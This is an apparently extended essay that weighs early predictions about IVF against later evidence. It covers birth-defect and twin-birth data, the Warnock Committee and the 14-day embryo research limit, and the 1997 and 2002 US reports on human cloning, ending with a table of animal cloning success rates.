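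Freezing embryos turned out to have effects that the Board did not list. Kjaer and Pinborg report that babies from frozen embryos are less likely than babies from fresh ones to be premature or underweight, but more likely to be unusually large, and that their mothers more often develop high blood pressure in pregnancy. These findings don't show whether freezing causes mutations, so the Board's warning about mutations remains unresolved.

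The early critics' most serious specific fear, that IVF would cause intellectual disability, has not come true. Kass and Ramsey were right that animal experiments could not settle the question. The evidence came from following the children, and it is mostly reassuring. A pooled analysis covering 45,263 children born after assisted reproduction found no increase in intellectual disability, and another covering 59,075 found no increase in autism.

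Nobody could have measured the actual risk of malformation in 1979, when the Board knew of only three IVF children. A study needs about 19,000 IVF children, and as many others for comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.9% to 3.4% by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a rise as large as the one Biggers suggested would have taken only about 730 children in each group. Sackett's monkeys might have revealed a disaster, but no feasible primate trial would have found one extra malformation per 200 births.

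### Does IVF pass Kass's test?

If Kass's standard means a risk no greater than in the general population, IVF narrowly fails it for malformations and fails by more for premature birth, which was not among the Board's four dangers. In the analysis of 52 studies, premature birth was 4.5 percentage points more common among singletons born after assisted reproduction, and death around the time of birth was 0.4 points more common.

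Part of the difference probably comes from the parents. People who need IVF are often older and may have diseases that affect a pregnancy however it begins. The children of healthy fertile couples are therefore a poor guide to how IVF patients' children would have fared if conceived without treatment.

To separate the effect of IVF treatment from that of the parents' fertility problems, Danish researchers compared the school marks of firstborn adolescents. They included a group whose mothers had conceived them naturally but sought fertility treatment for a second child. After the researchers adjusted for the parents' education and social position, both this group and the IVF adolescents scored slightly lower than children of fertile mothers. The two groups had similar marks, so IVF treatment can't account for much of the gap.

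Similarly, a Canadian study found that the risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was 17% higher after assisted reproduction, but also 12% higher among children whose infertile parents had conceived without treatment. Neither study measured malformations, so they can't show how much of the extra half-point in the Nordic registers comes from infertility and how much from treatment. The small excess after ICSI suggests that the laboratory procedure accounts for some of it.

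Kass's own argument about fairness supports comparing IVF with natural conception by infertile couples. If society lets carriers of genetic disease have children, it is hard to see why infertile patients should have to match the healthiest parents. By this comparison, IVF children do no worse in school marks and only slightly worse on ADHD, but it remains uncertain whether they have more malformations.

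Walters raised a problem for any test of this kind, which is that a child conceived by IVF would usually not have existed otherwise. Natural conception was therefore not a safer alternative for that child. Parents and health services can use the comparison of rates to estimate how many children are likely to need care, but it does not show that IVF made any particular child worse off. The comparison still matters when a doctor can choose between a safer and a riskier way of doing IVF, as the history of twins shows.

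### Twins, the harm that the Board missed

Multiple births became one of the main ways IVF harmed children. Twins are more often premature and underweight, which raises their risk of death, cerebral palsy and other lasting problems. In Europe, 28% of births after assisted reproduction in 1997 were twin births, according to Kjaer and Pinborg. If that figure counts deliveries, about 44% of the children were twins, because each twin delivery produces two children.

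The Ethics Advisory Board did not foresee this. Its report lists risks to women, including ovarian cysts, repeated surgery and ectopic pregnancy, and the four sources of damage to the embryo, but not multiple births. When the Board discussed research on spare embryos, it imagined doctors fertilising several eggs and transferring only one.

The Ethics Advisory Board had a clue in Robert Foote's review of the work on farm animals, which it published in the appendix to its report. Foote wrote that transferring two embryos increased a cow's chance of pregnancy, and he cited an article on ways to produce twins in cattle. Doctors whose patients faced repeated failed attempts had the same reason to transfer more than one embryo.

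The danger was easy to overlook because the success rate was low at the time. Suppose a doctor transfers two embryos, each with the same independent chance *p* of becoming a baby. The share of births that are twins is then *p* ÷ (2 − *p*). At the 6% success rate reported in 1979, a second embryo would raise the chance of a birth from 6% to about 12%, and only 3% of births would be twins. At a 30% success rate, 18% of births would be twins, and transferring three embryos would raise the share of multiple births to about a third. Better laboratory work therefore increased the harm until doctors transferred fewer embryos.

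Rates have since fallen at different speeds:

| Region | Earlier twin birth rate | Later twin birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 28% (1997) | 15% (2016) |
| United States | 27% (2000) | 10% (2018) |
| Nordic countries | Nearly 30% (1994) | 4–13% (2014), now below 5% |

In Britain, the HFEA has set clinics targets for reducing multiple births. The United States has no equivalent regulator, and clinics there rely mainly on guidelines from their professional society. The American rate still fell further than the European average, so a national regulator is evidently not the only way to reduce twin births. Kjaer and Pinborg note that clinics in many countries still routinely transfer two embryos, even when a patient has a good chance of success with one.

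The children's health improved as twin births declined. In the Nordic countries, premature birth, low birth weight and stillbirth after IVF all became less common, and the risk of cerebral palsy fell between the early 1990s and 2015. The decline in twins can't explain all of this improvement, because singletons also did better. *Perinatal outcome in children born after assisted reproductive technologies* reports this finding and suggests that clinics were treating healthier women by then. Transferring one embryo may also have helped singletons, since some singletons begin as twins, and losing the other twin early in pregnancy makes premature birth more likely.

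The five labels apply only to forecasts, and the Board made none about twins in its 1979 report. A fair record of its work therefore needs a separate list of the important harms it never mentioned.

### The call for worldwide data

The Board wanted to learn from clinics that used IVF without proper experimental controls. It recommended that the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development work with professional societies and foreign governments to collect, analyse and publish data from around the world. It also recommended that the institute consider giving practitioners a basic protocol so that they would all record the same vital information.

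Much of the best evidence came instead from countries that already registered nearly every birth. *Cardiovascular disease, obesity, and type 2 diabetes in children born after assisted reproductive technology* describes the Nordic system, in which reporting of births is compulsory and the registers hold the mother's age, weight and smoking habits as well as the baby's birth weight and length of gestation. Sweden began recording IVF deliveries under the mother's personal identity number in 1982, three years after the Board's report. Researchers can therefore link a treatment to the resulting child, and they have combined the records of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

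These registers also had gaps. Until 2007 Swedish clinics reported only treatments that led to a delivery, so the data were enough to study the children but not to calculate how often IVF failed. Norwegian clinics report treatments that result in a pregnancy confirmed by ultrasound at six or seven weeks.

Researchers elsewhere still lack the common protocol the Board had in mind. Bhat and colleagues attribute the conflicting results in their 70 studies partly to differences in design, sample size and the definition of a congenital anomaly. A shared definition from the early 1980s would have made those studies much easier to combine.

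The Board also said it would accept laboratory research on human IVF only if researchers told the public as soon as evidence began to show a higher risk of abnormal offspring than in natural reproduction. The Nordic figures show a higher risk, so this duty to warn applies, whatever share of the risk comes from the parents. A couple warned honestly today would learn that about 34 in every 1,000 singletons born after IVF have a malformation, compared with 29 in 1,000 conceived naturally, and that transferring two embryos adds the much larger risks of a twin pregnancy.

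## Checking the feared social consequences of IVF and the 14-day limit

Healthy children would not have satisfied every critic of IVF. Kass and others told the Ethics Advisory Board that the technique would lead doctors and researchers on to practices worse than IVF itself. The Board gathered eight such fears from its witnesses and from earlier writers:

- surrogacy, in which one woman carries a child for others to raise
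- commercial banks of human eggs and embryos
- the screening and selection of embryos
- the genetic manipulation of embryos
- the cloning of human beings
- hybrids of humans and animals
- gestation outside the body, all the way to viability
- a loss of respect for human life among researchers, families and society

Unlike the critics, some writers counted embryo screening and gestation outside the body among the possible benefits of IVF, and Robert Edwards added choosing a child's sex.

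The Board answered these fears in about a page. It accepted that people could abuse IVF, as they could other technologies, but thought a broad ban on the research "neither justified nor wise". It considered cloning and hybrids an uncertain or remote risk. It thought legislators or regulators could contain surrogacy, and that good judgment based on accurate information could prevent other abuses. It also warned the government not to intrude on couples' decisions about having children.

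### The eight fears in 2026

Each fear combines the claims that some practice will appear, that it will do harm, and that IVF will be responsible. People who argue about whether the critics were right often fail to distinguish these claims. The table separates them and scores only whether the practice appeared. Nobody gave dates, so a practice that has not appeared yet counts as undecided.

| Feared development | What had happened by 2026 | Was it the harm feared? | IVF's part in it | Score |
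|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | Established, and legal for pay in many American states | Disputed | Widened an older practice | Borne out |
| Commercial egg and embryo banks | Companies sell frozen donor eggs | Yes, for those who object to the sale itself | Essential, though sperm banks came first | Borne out |
| Embryo screening and selection | Established for inherited disease; some companies also rank embryos by predicted traits | Disputed | Essential | Borne out |
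| Genetic manipulation | Edited embryos, and a few births | Yes, for most critics | Essential | Borne out |
| Cloned human beings | No confirmed birth | Cannot be judged yet | Cannot be judged yet | Undecided |
| Human–animal hybrids | Embryos in laboratories, no known pregnancy | Only for those who object to the embryos | Supplied some of the methods | Borne out for embryos only |
| Gestation outside the body | Not achieved in humans | Cannot be judged yet | Cannot be judged yet | Undecided |
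| Loss of respect for life | No agreed measure | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Too vague to check |

The critics deserve less credit than these scores might suggest, because several of the practices already had a precedent in 1979. Sperm banks existed. Researchers had taken cells from cattle embryos to determine their sex, although this damaged many of the embryos, and had stored mouse embryos at −195°C for more than a year before raising normal offspring from them. Someone familiar with animal breeding could have predicted egg banks and embryo screening by assuming that doctors would use breeders' methods on people.

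### Surrogacy and the sale of eggs

Kass was right to expect strong demand for donation, which about one in five British IVF births now involves. He also thought that meeting the demand for donors and surrogates would compromise "the virtues of family, lineage, and heterosexuality". A scorer can't check that claim in the same way, because Kass saw some new kinds of family as the damage itself. He would see a lesbian couple having a child by donor sperm as confirming his fear, while the clinic that treated them would consider it a success.

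Of the feared consequences, surrogacy is the hardest to attribute to IVF. A surrogate can conceive by artificial insemination, as happened in the best-known early dispute, the American "Baby M" case of the 1980s. But IVF allowed a surrogate to carry a child who was not genetically hers. This appealed to couples who wanted a child genetically their own and to women who would not have given up a genetic child.

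The law affected commercial surrogacy at least as much as the technique did. *Infertility*, a chapter of a biography of Mary Warnock (Graham, 2021), mentions proposals in the early 1980s for commercial surrogacy in Britain, similar to the practice in the United States. Parliament banned commercial agencies through the Surrogacy Arrangements Act in 1985. American rules on assisted reproduction remain a patchwork of state laws, as *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) notes, and many states allow payment. Clinics in both countries had the same technology. The Board was right that legislation could contain the trade, but it did not predict whether American legislators would want to.

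On commerce more generally, Kass anticipated more than the Warnock Committee did five years later. He had warned of two developments that, according to *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021), the British committee failed to anticipate: a lucrative market in fertility services, and growing acceptance that clinics should treat people outside the model of a family with a father and a mother.

### Choosing among embryos

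Doctors first screened embryos to help couples who carried a serious inherited disease. They removed one or more cells from each embryo, tested the DNA and transferred an embryo without the disease. This was one of Warnock's arguments for embryo research in the House of Lords debate of December 1989. Some of those who wrote the Board's report had feared even this use. They argued that refusing to transfer a grossly abnormal embryo was a first step towards deciding which fetuses or persons were unworthy to live. Screening has spread, but that doesn't show that people value disabled lives less than they did. Many countries have strengthened the legal rights of disabled people over the same decades, and prenatal testing followed by abortion was already available without IVF.

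Selecting embryos by *polygenic score* comes closer to what critics feared. The score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait such as height, or the risk of a common disease. American companies now sell these scores to IVF patients, and some include predictions of intelligence. British law limits embryo testing to purposes such as avoiding serious inherited disease, so clinics there may not rank embryos by height or intelligence.

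If a score accounts for 10% of the variation in IQ across the population, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would raise expected IQ by about 3.9 points over choosing at random. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard deviation of the predictions is √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 points. Predictions for embryos from the same parents have about half the variance, so their standard deviation is about 3.4 points. The best of five embryos lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, and 1.16 × 3.4 is about 3.9.

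Even this small gain assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, that all five embryos are healthy, and that the chosen one leads to a birth. Parents can't yet choose a child's intelligence in any strong sense. But the critics' objection did not depend on selection working well, and companies can sell weak predictions. The forecast that people would select embryos for ordinary traits has come true. No one knows whether this harms the children, for example by raising their parents' expectations, because few have been born and the oldest are still young.

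### Did one step lead to the next?

Kass gave the Board a more precise forecast than the eight general fears. He listed five procedures that scientists were likely to apply to human embryos:

1. growing them in the laboratory past the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms in the first week
2. making hybrids or chimeras, which mix cells from different embryos or species
3. adding, removing or altering genes
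4. transplanting nuclei, as in cloning
5. freezing

Researchers have since done all five. Kass's prediction is probably the best social forecast in the 1979 report, and he reached it by looking at how people justified the work. Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University had applied for money to study fertilisation in the laboratory. The reasons for funding him were that it is good to learn about human embryos, that the knowledge may lead to treatments, that only human embryos can provide it, and that nobody should censor science. Kass pointed out that each reason would equally support the later, more ambitious experiments.

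This is a *slippery-slope argument*, or wedge argument, which has two forms. The logical form is that anyone who accepts the reasons for the first step must also accept the next one. The predictive form is that people who take the first step will go on to take the next. Gorovitz accepted Kass's logical point and agreed that supporters should therefore state their reasons carefully. A supporter could add that research must stop before the embryo can feel anything, and the reasons would then no longer justify every later step. Gorovitz doubted the predictive form. He trusted people to use good judgment, and cited policies on abortion and on the care of patients in irreversible coma as examples.

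Kass's five correct predictions do not settle this disagreement. They show that the later steps happened, but not that the earlier steps made them more acceptable, as a slippery-slope argument requires. Scientists might have wanted to edit or freeze embryos whatever the public thought of IVF. Gorovitz's position would also have allowed most of the same experiments. He thought the research that Kass placed at the bottom of the slope could be useful.

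Hybrids are the best evidence for Gorovitz. Short saw the real danger as somebody putting a hybrid embryo into a womb, and thought technical and ethical safeguards could prevent it. Britain later allowed researchers to make embryos that combine human and animal material, under licence, and made it a crime to transfer them to a woman or an animal. Nobody is known to have done so. So far, people have gone part of the way down this slope and stopped where Short suggested.

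Kass's last fear was that embryo research would erode scientists' own respect for life. The Board found no other author who discussed the effect on researchers. Nobody measured researchers' attitudes in 1979, so there is no baseline to compare today's attitudes with.

### How the Warnock Committee reasoned

Britain asked Warnock, who had almost no education in biology, and fifteen colleagues to decide where to stop. The committee received about 400 submissions, mostly from organisations. According to Graham, Warnock wanted its members to ask of each technique whether it was morally wrong and, if so, whether the law should forbid it. Banning an act might be unwise even if the act was wrong. For example, artificial insemination needs so little skill that enforcing a ban would require people to inform on their neighbours, which Warnock thought most people would also find objectionable.

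Warnock found the usual methods of moral reasoning little help with embryos. The Bible does not mention embryos in laboratories, and a utilitarian, who weighs benefits against harms, must first decide whether a cluster of cells counts as something that can be harmed, which was the point in dispute. Warnock therefore gave moral feeling a large role, following David Hume, who held that morality "was more properly felt than judged of". She thought argument still mattered because it could change what people felt. Someone who found sperm donation abhorrent might feel differently after hearing from childless women.

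The committee concluded that an early embryo is alive but is not yet a person. Its members all agreed that IVF should continue under licence. A majority also accepted embryo research, arguing that IVF often failed, that only research could improve it, and that an embryo in its first two weeks could not conceivably feel pain. The committee thought research on older embryos should be a crime.

Seven of the sixteen members disagreed with some part of the committee's advice on research. John Marshall, a Catholic neurologist, and the committee's two social workers opposed all experiments on embryos. They argued that nobody could establish an embryo's human status at any stage. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. David Davies, a former editor of *Nature*, and Wendy Greengross, a family doctor, wrote a separate dissent on surrogacy.

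### What lasted and what Parliament reversed

The committee's most durable recommendation was a new licensing authority for clinics and embryo research, independent of doctors and churches, with a lay chair and a majority of lay members. Parliament created it in 1990 as the HFEA. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* calls the model remarkably resilient. An Act sets the main limits, criminal penalties enforce the licensing rules, and the regulator can revise its codes of practice without waiting for Parliament. A later parliamentary review, described in PET's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*, found that the Act and the HFEA were struggling to keep up with medicine and social attitudes, but that Warnock's foundations were still sound. The legal scholar Emma Cave also judges that the Warnock report has held up over time.

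The committee advised that sperm donors should remain anonymous for life, but that children should be able to learn the donor's ethnic origin and genetic health at 18. Parliament adopted this advice, then reversed it in 2005 after public pressure, so that people conceived from later donations can learn the donor's identity at 18. The committee had heard little from adults conceived this way, but Graham, the biographer, had already warned a symposium in 1972 that such children might discover the truth by accident and suffer for it, and had suggested telling them before adolescence. Graham writes that sperm has become harder to obtain since the change, but gives no figures.

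On *surrogacy*, most of the committee wanted to ban commercial agencies, make contracts unenforceable and prosecute professionals who helped arrange a surrogate pregnancy. Warnock had introduced the subject by waving a Sunday newspaper at the members and saying "We can't have this, can we?" Within months of the report's publication, she decided that the two dissenters had been right to oppose criminal penalties, and blamed herself for pushing the other members into her view. British law still bans commercial agencies, and surrogacy contracts remain unenforceable, but doctors may now help and non-profit organisations may introduce surrogates to intended parents.

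The committee also wanted doctors to discourage widows from using a dead husband's sperm, and the law to disregard any resulting child for inheritance. Under the 1990 Act, such a child had no legal father. Diane Blood, whose husband had died before he could give written consent, won a court case in 1997 that let her take his sperm abroad for treatment, and she had two sons. In 2003 Parliament allowed birth certificates to name a dead father, but the inheritance rule still applies.

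In each of these reversals, the committee had considered a group of people mainly as a problem for others to manage, and the law changed after some of those people, or others on their behalf, pressed for it. The committee's advice on who should receive treatment avoided this because it set no criteria. It only asked consultants to explain any refusal, and so did not rule out treating single women and lesbian couples, which angered some people. The committee's hope for enough free treatment on the National Health Service was not met, and private clinics still dominate.

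### Why 14 days?

The Ethics Advisory Board used the 14-day limit five years before Warnock. One of its conditions for acceptable research was that nobody should keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond "the completion of implantation", when an embryo has finished attaching to the womb. The Board put this at 14 days after fertilisation but did not explain the choice. The theologian Charles Curran had testified to the Board that truly human life begins two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, so the limit would have been consistent with at least one witness's view.

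The British committee reached the same 14-day limit for a different reason. Franklin reconstructed the decision from government files released in 2016. At a meeting on 9 November 1983, members had a paper that offered three possible limits: five or six days, when implantation begins; 11 or 12 days, when it ends; and 14 days. Under the Board's reasoning, which relied on the end of implantation, the limit would have been two or three days earlier. The committee relied on Anne McLaren, its leading biologist, who pointed to the *primitive streak*, a band of cells that appears at about 14 days. McLaren explained that the nervous system later develops from these cells, and argued that an embryo without them could not feel pain. The streak also marks roughly the last point at which one embryo can split into twins, which some philosophers take to mean there is no definite individual before then.

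Members preferred to count days because people could argue about whether the primitive streak had appeared. Critics called this arbitrary and asked why a scientist should become a criminal on day 16. Warnock replied that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also arbitrary, but that it works because people accept it, and that they need to know exactly what the limit is. The 1990 Act used both tests, requiring research to stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

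Public acceptance was far from certain. The first item on the agenda that November was a count of the letters received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Letter writers are a poor sample of the public, and a later questionnaire in a women's magazine found support for the committee's proposals. Still, members had reason to want a limit that would reassure people. Their officials had advised that the public would accept research only "within certain clearly defined limits".

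### Who decided what an embryo was?

In *Experiments in Democracy* (2017), a history of American disputes over embryo research, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that expert bodies set the terms of the public debate before the public could join it. They treated the nature of the embryo as a scientific matter and invited everyone else to discuss the ethics within that description. A citizen who disputed the description then looked ignorant of biology, even though the disagreement might be moral. For example, some scientists and ethicists used the term "pre-embryo" for the first two weeks, and anyone who accepts that term has already partly accepted the research.

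Franklin's files contain a good British example, although Franklin admires the result. At its first meeting the committee agreed to use "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. A paper that officials circulated in October 1983 then introduced, in a clumsy bracketed sentence, a "pre-embryonic period" before "the embryo proper" can be identified. Another paper, for the November meeting, explained that most cells of the early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and that the fetus and child come from a small group within it. The biology was accurate, but each paper narrowed the meaning of "embryo", and by the end a member could agree to experiments on something no longer quite described as one.

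Hurlbut's criticism only partly fits the British case. The committee said openly that the beginning of life was a matter of belief as much as science, and chose to ask how much protection an embryo deserved. Three members still opposed all research despite the new vocabulary. Parliament's Act used the plain word "embryo" from fertilisation onwards. The framing probably made agreement easier, but people on both sides could recognise it as framing.

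### What happened when the limit began to matter

For more than 25 years the limit barely restricted scientists. In 1979 nobody could keep a human embryo growing past the blastocyst stage. In an October 1983 paper, officials warned that the reasons for any cut-off point "could be overturned by a breakthrough in technology". That forecast deserves a score of "borne out", but it was the officials' own and not one of the committee's conclusions.

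In 2016, two teams, publishing in *Nature* and *Nature Cell Biology*, grew human embryos for nearly two weeks without any tissue from a womb, and stopped because of the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on whether to reconsider the limit. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, thought Parliament was unlikely to act without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

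Official bodies then moved, one after another, in the same direction:

| Year | Body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | International Society for Stem Cell Research | Removed culture past 14 days from its list of banned research, without setting a new limit |
| 2023 | Health Council of the Netherlands | Recommended 28 days |
| 2024 | HFEA | Recommended case-by-case permission for up to 28 days |
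| 2026 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Recommended a legal maximum of 30 days |

The stem-cell society's guidelines do not override national law, so British researchers still had to stop at 14 days. The society asked for public discussion first, then special review of each project where the law allowed research past 14 days. The argument for a 28-day limit is that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which few researchers can observe. *Human embryo research*, a review by the law firm Bristows, calls this period a "black box". Researchers can study later stages of pregnancy using tissue that women donate after abortions.

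The HFEA, the British regulator, asked for a broader revision of the law in *Modernising fertility law* (2023), citing 33 years of change in clinics, science and public attitudes since the Act. In November 2024 it proposed extending the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA relied on evidence of public support for an extension if regulation stays robust. The HFEA's chief executive acknowledged that some opponents reject all embryo research, while others accept the present limit but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for a longer one.

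Embryo models make the count of days less useful. Researchers grow them from stem cells, without fertilisation, and the most advanced ones resemble real embryos. A rule that counts days from fertilisation does not clearly apply to them, and a model may reach a given stage faster or more slowly than an embryo would. The HFEA put such models on the agenda of its *Authority meeting* (2025) for a decision. Starr's *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (2026) reports an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for this research. As the title suggests, the question is which features of a model matter morally, an argument that Warnock's committee had counted days partly to avoid.

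On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its own review, which found a strong case for allowing research on embryos up to 30 days. The extra time would let scientists watch the first organs form and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, close. The Council expects the research to lead to better IVF success rates, fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of developmental conditions. Parliament would first have to change the law. Applicants would then have to justify a time limit for each project that went past 14 days, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

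More than 200 people took part in a public dialogue that the Council had helped to commission. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), a project page updated with the results, reports that most participants at the main summit wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to put it. The organisers did not ask them to vote on the options. Participants wanted research to stop before an embryo could feel pain. The dialogue therefore supports having a limit, but it can't show that the public chose 30 days.

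### A compromise, or a line that moves?

Supporters see the 14-day rule as a successful compromise that gave scientists legal certainty and the public a promise that Parliament kept. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, call it a "shining example" of policy made by agreement across disciplines, though they ask whether it should change. On this view, a democracy should revise a limit openly, after a long review, when the facts change. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, argues that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists can't do it without studying the days when these problems begin.

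Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule ever restrained anyone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor points out that scientists accepted the limit when they could not reach it and began asking for an extension once they could. The rule may have been "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Smajdor also notes that the public learns about the benefits of embryo research from scientists, who stand to gain from it, and that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Those promises were also forecasts and should be checked as strictly as Kass's warnings.

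The dates support part of each reading. All the official pressure since 2016 has been to lengthen the limit, as we would expect from Smajdor's account. But for ten years the rule has stopped experiments that scientists wanted to do, so it has been more than a symbol. Some peers warned in 1989 that 14 days was the start of a slippery slope and that worse would follow "before too long". Parliament has not changed the limit in 36 years, so the forecast was wrong in any ordinary sense of "before too long".

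Whether a 30-day limit would break the original bargain depends on why the limit was set at 14. If the reason was pain, 30 days still leaves a wide margin, because even the cautious estimates in the 1979 report put the first responses to stimuli at eight to ten weeks. If the reason was that an individual exists once the primitive streak appears, a 30-day limit would abandon that principle, and better IVF would not answer the objection. If the reason was only that the public would accept 14 days, any limit the public accepts would do. Warnock's speed-limit argument is closest to this last position, which makes the rule easy both to defend and to change.

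A scorer can set a test now for the next round of this dispute. The Nuffield Council describes research past 14 days as "increasingly feasible", so a 30-day limit could again be beyond what most laboratories can do when it takes effect. If Parliament adopts that limit and official bodies propose a later one within about ten years of the first embryo grown to nearly 30 days, there will be a second case supporting Smajdor's reading. If they propose no change, even though scientists can go further and want to, it will be the first time the limit has come under pressure without anyone in authority asking to move it.

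## Checking the verdicts on human cloning

In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board set human cloning aside as an uncertain or remote risk of IVF. On 23 February 1997 *The Observer* reported that Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep from an adult's cell. The next day President Clinton asked his new National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report within ninety days, and a week later he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning. BioCentury's *Winnowing down the focus on cloning* (1997) reported that the members had added a meeting on 7 June to vote on their recommendations. They sent Clinton the report two days later, 105 days after his request. Arthur Caplan later wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that political events swept over the young commission and that it "never quite recovered its footing".

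### What the Commission decided in 1997

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) deals only with making a child from the cell of an existing person. The members disagreed about some of the ethics of doing this, but they agreed that nobody in a public or private laboratory should attempt it "at this time", because the technique was not safe.

The commissions had little evidence. Wilmut's team had fused 277 udder cells with eggs whose nuclei they had removed. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one of those became a lamb, Dolly. Nobody had repeated the experiment or knew whether Dolly had hidden defects. In an earlier trial with cells from sheep embryos, the same team had produced four lambs, two of which died shortly after birth.

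The Commission concluded that cloning a child would be a premature experiment with unacceptable risks. It thought the danger might justify a ban even if people had a fundamental right to reproduce this way. Some people feared that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of individuality, or that parents would treat children as objects. The Commission called the psychological harms "more speculative" and wanted a longer public debate about them. It rejected outright the popular fear that someone could clone "a physics department of Albert Einsteins", because upbringing and chance, as well as genes, shape people.

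The report also listed five open scientific questions, and most of them now have an answer.

| Question in 1997 | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Can anyone repeat the procedure? | Yes, in at least seven species of mammal by 2002 and more than twenty since |
| Do species differ in how well it works? | Yes, widely |
| Will chemical marks on the parents' genes cause trouble? | Faulty gene marks of several kinds are a main cause of failure |
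| Will an old donor cell produce a prematurely old animal? | Mostly not; one team recloned mice for 25 generations |
| Will mutations in the donor cell cause cancer or other disease? | Unsettled, since few researchers have followed clones into old age |

On the fourth question, the Commission made its own forecast. The ends of chromosomes shorten as cells divide, and the Commission thought an egg would probably restore them, because eggs are rich in the enzyme that lengthens them. Carol Greider, a member of the Commission, had helped discover this enzyme. Later work on cattle and mice largely supported the forecast, although Dolly's chromosome ends were rather short.

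### A ban with an expiry date

The Commission asked Congress to ban cloning a child, with a *sunset clause* ending the ban after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Under the *Recommendations of the Commission*, before the ban expired, an oversight body would report on the state of the science and the ethical and social issues. The same day, Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, asked for "prompt enactment" of a bill on these lines. A draft bill in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council gave the review to the Commission itself. The Commission would have four and a half years to report on whether to keep the ban, and the draft extended its life to five years so that it could do so.

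An expiry date suited the Commission's reasoning. Safety was the only ground for a ban on which all the members agreed, and a technique can become safer, so a permanent ban might outlast the reason for it. The campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and predicted that it would lapse just as commercial cloning began. That prediction was not borne out, since five years from the report was June 2002 and no company has yet produced a cloned child.

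Congress never passed the bill, but its record suggests a different weakness in the sunset clause. A ban enacted in mid-1997 would have expired between 2000 and 2002, while several fertility doctors were announcing plans to clone a child. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed these plans, yet Congress failed to pass a ban in 1998 and again in 2001–02 because members could not agree on whether it should also cover research on cloned embryos. The same disagreement might well have blocked a renewal. A rule with a sunset clause lapses if the legislature does nothing. This is useful when support for the rule has faded, but it also means that a deadlock over a related question can end a rule that almost everyone wants.

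### The President's Council asks for a permanent ban

In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously rejected an expiry date for a ban on cloning to produce children. The Council feared that a temporary ban would waste what might be the country's best chance to ban it permanently before anybody cloned a child. Few of the arguments were new. Leon Kass, the chair, had been writing about the moral dangers of cloning since 1967. *The New Atlantis* (2015), which published a long defence of the Council's report, quotes the bioethicist Daniel Callahan's claim that people had already discussed all the arguments in the 1970s.

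The Council turned the Commission's temporary objection about safety into a lasting one:

1. An experiment in making a child exposes someone who cannot consent to risks at the most sensitive stage of life.
2. The risk must therefore be extremely low, arguably no higher than when egg and sperm unite.
3. Success in animals can't show that the risk is this low in humans, because the same technique works very differently in different species.
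4. The first human attempts would therefore always carry an unknown and possibly large risk, so there is no ethical way to find out whether cloning is safe.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would also have stopped IVF, which Kass had opposed on similar grounds in 1971. The Council acknowledged the resemblance but replied that the good results of IVF did not prove that the first attempts were ethical, and that the two techniques differ biologically. In IVF, egg and sperm start a process that evolution has shaped over millions of years, whereas in cloning the egg has to return the genes of a specialised cell to their embryonic state, which often goes wrong.

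Some defenders of cloning pointed out, as Walters had about IVF, that the child would not otherwise exist. The Council answered that parents who cause a child's disability, for example by taking drugs during pregnancy, do wrong even if the child is glad to be alive.

The President's Council on Bioethics also listed five social concerns: the child's sense of identity, the treatment of children as manufactured products, a new eugenics, confused family relations, and a change in how society regards children. All five remain undecided because there are no cloned children to study. Identical twins show that having the same genes as someone else need not harm a child. But twins grow up together, whereas the Council worried about a child whose "original" had already lived.

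### How dangerous cloning proved to be

The table shows how many transferred embryos led to a live birth. The President's Council on Bioethics compiled the figures for 1997 to 2002 from published experiments, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai produced the monkeys.

| Animal and year of report | Source of the cloned cells | Embryos transferred | Live births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
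| Sheep (Dolly), 1997 | Adult | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Mice, 1998 | Adult | 2,468 | 31 | 1.3% |
| Cattle, 1998 | Adult | 10 | 8, of which 4 soon died | 80% |
| Cat, 2002 | Adult | 87 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | Fetus | 79 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | Adult | 181 | 2, both of which soon died | 1.1% |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024 | Fetus | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |

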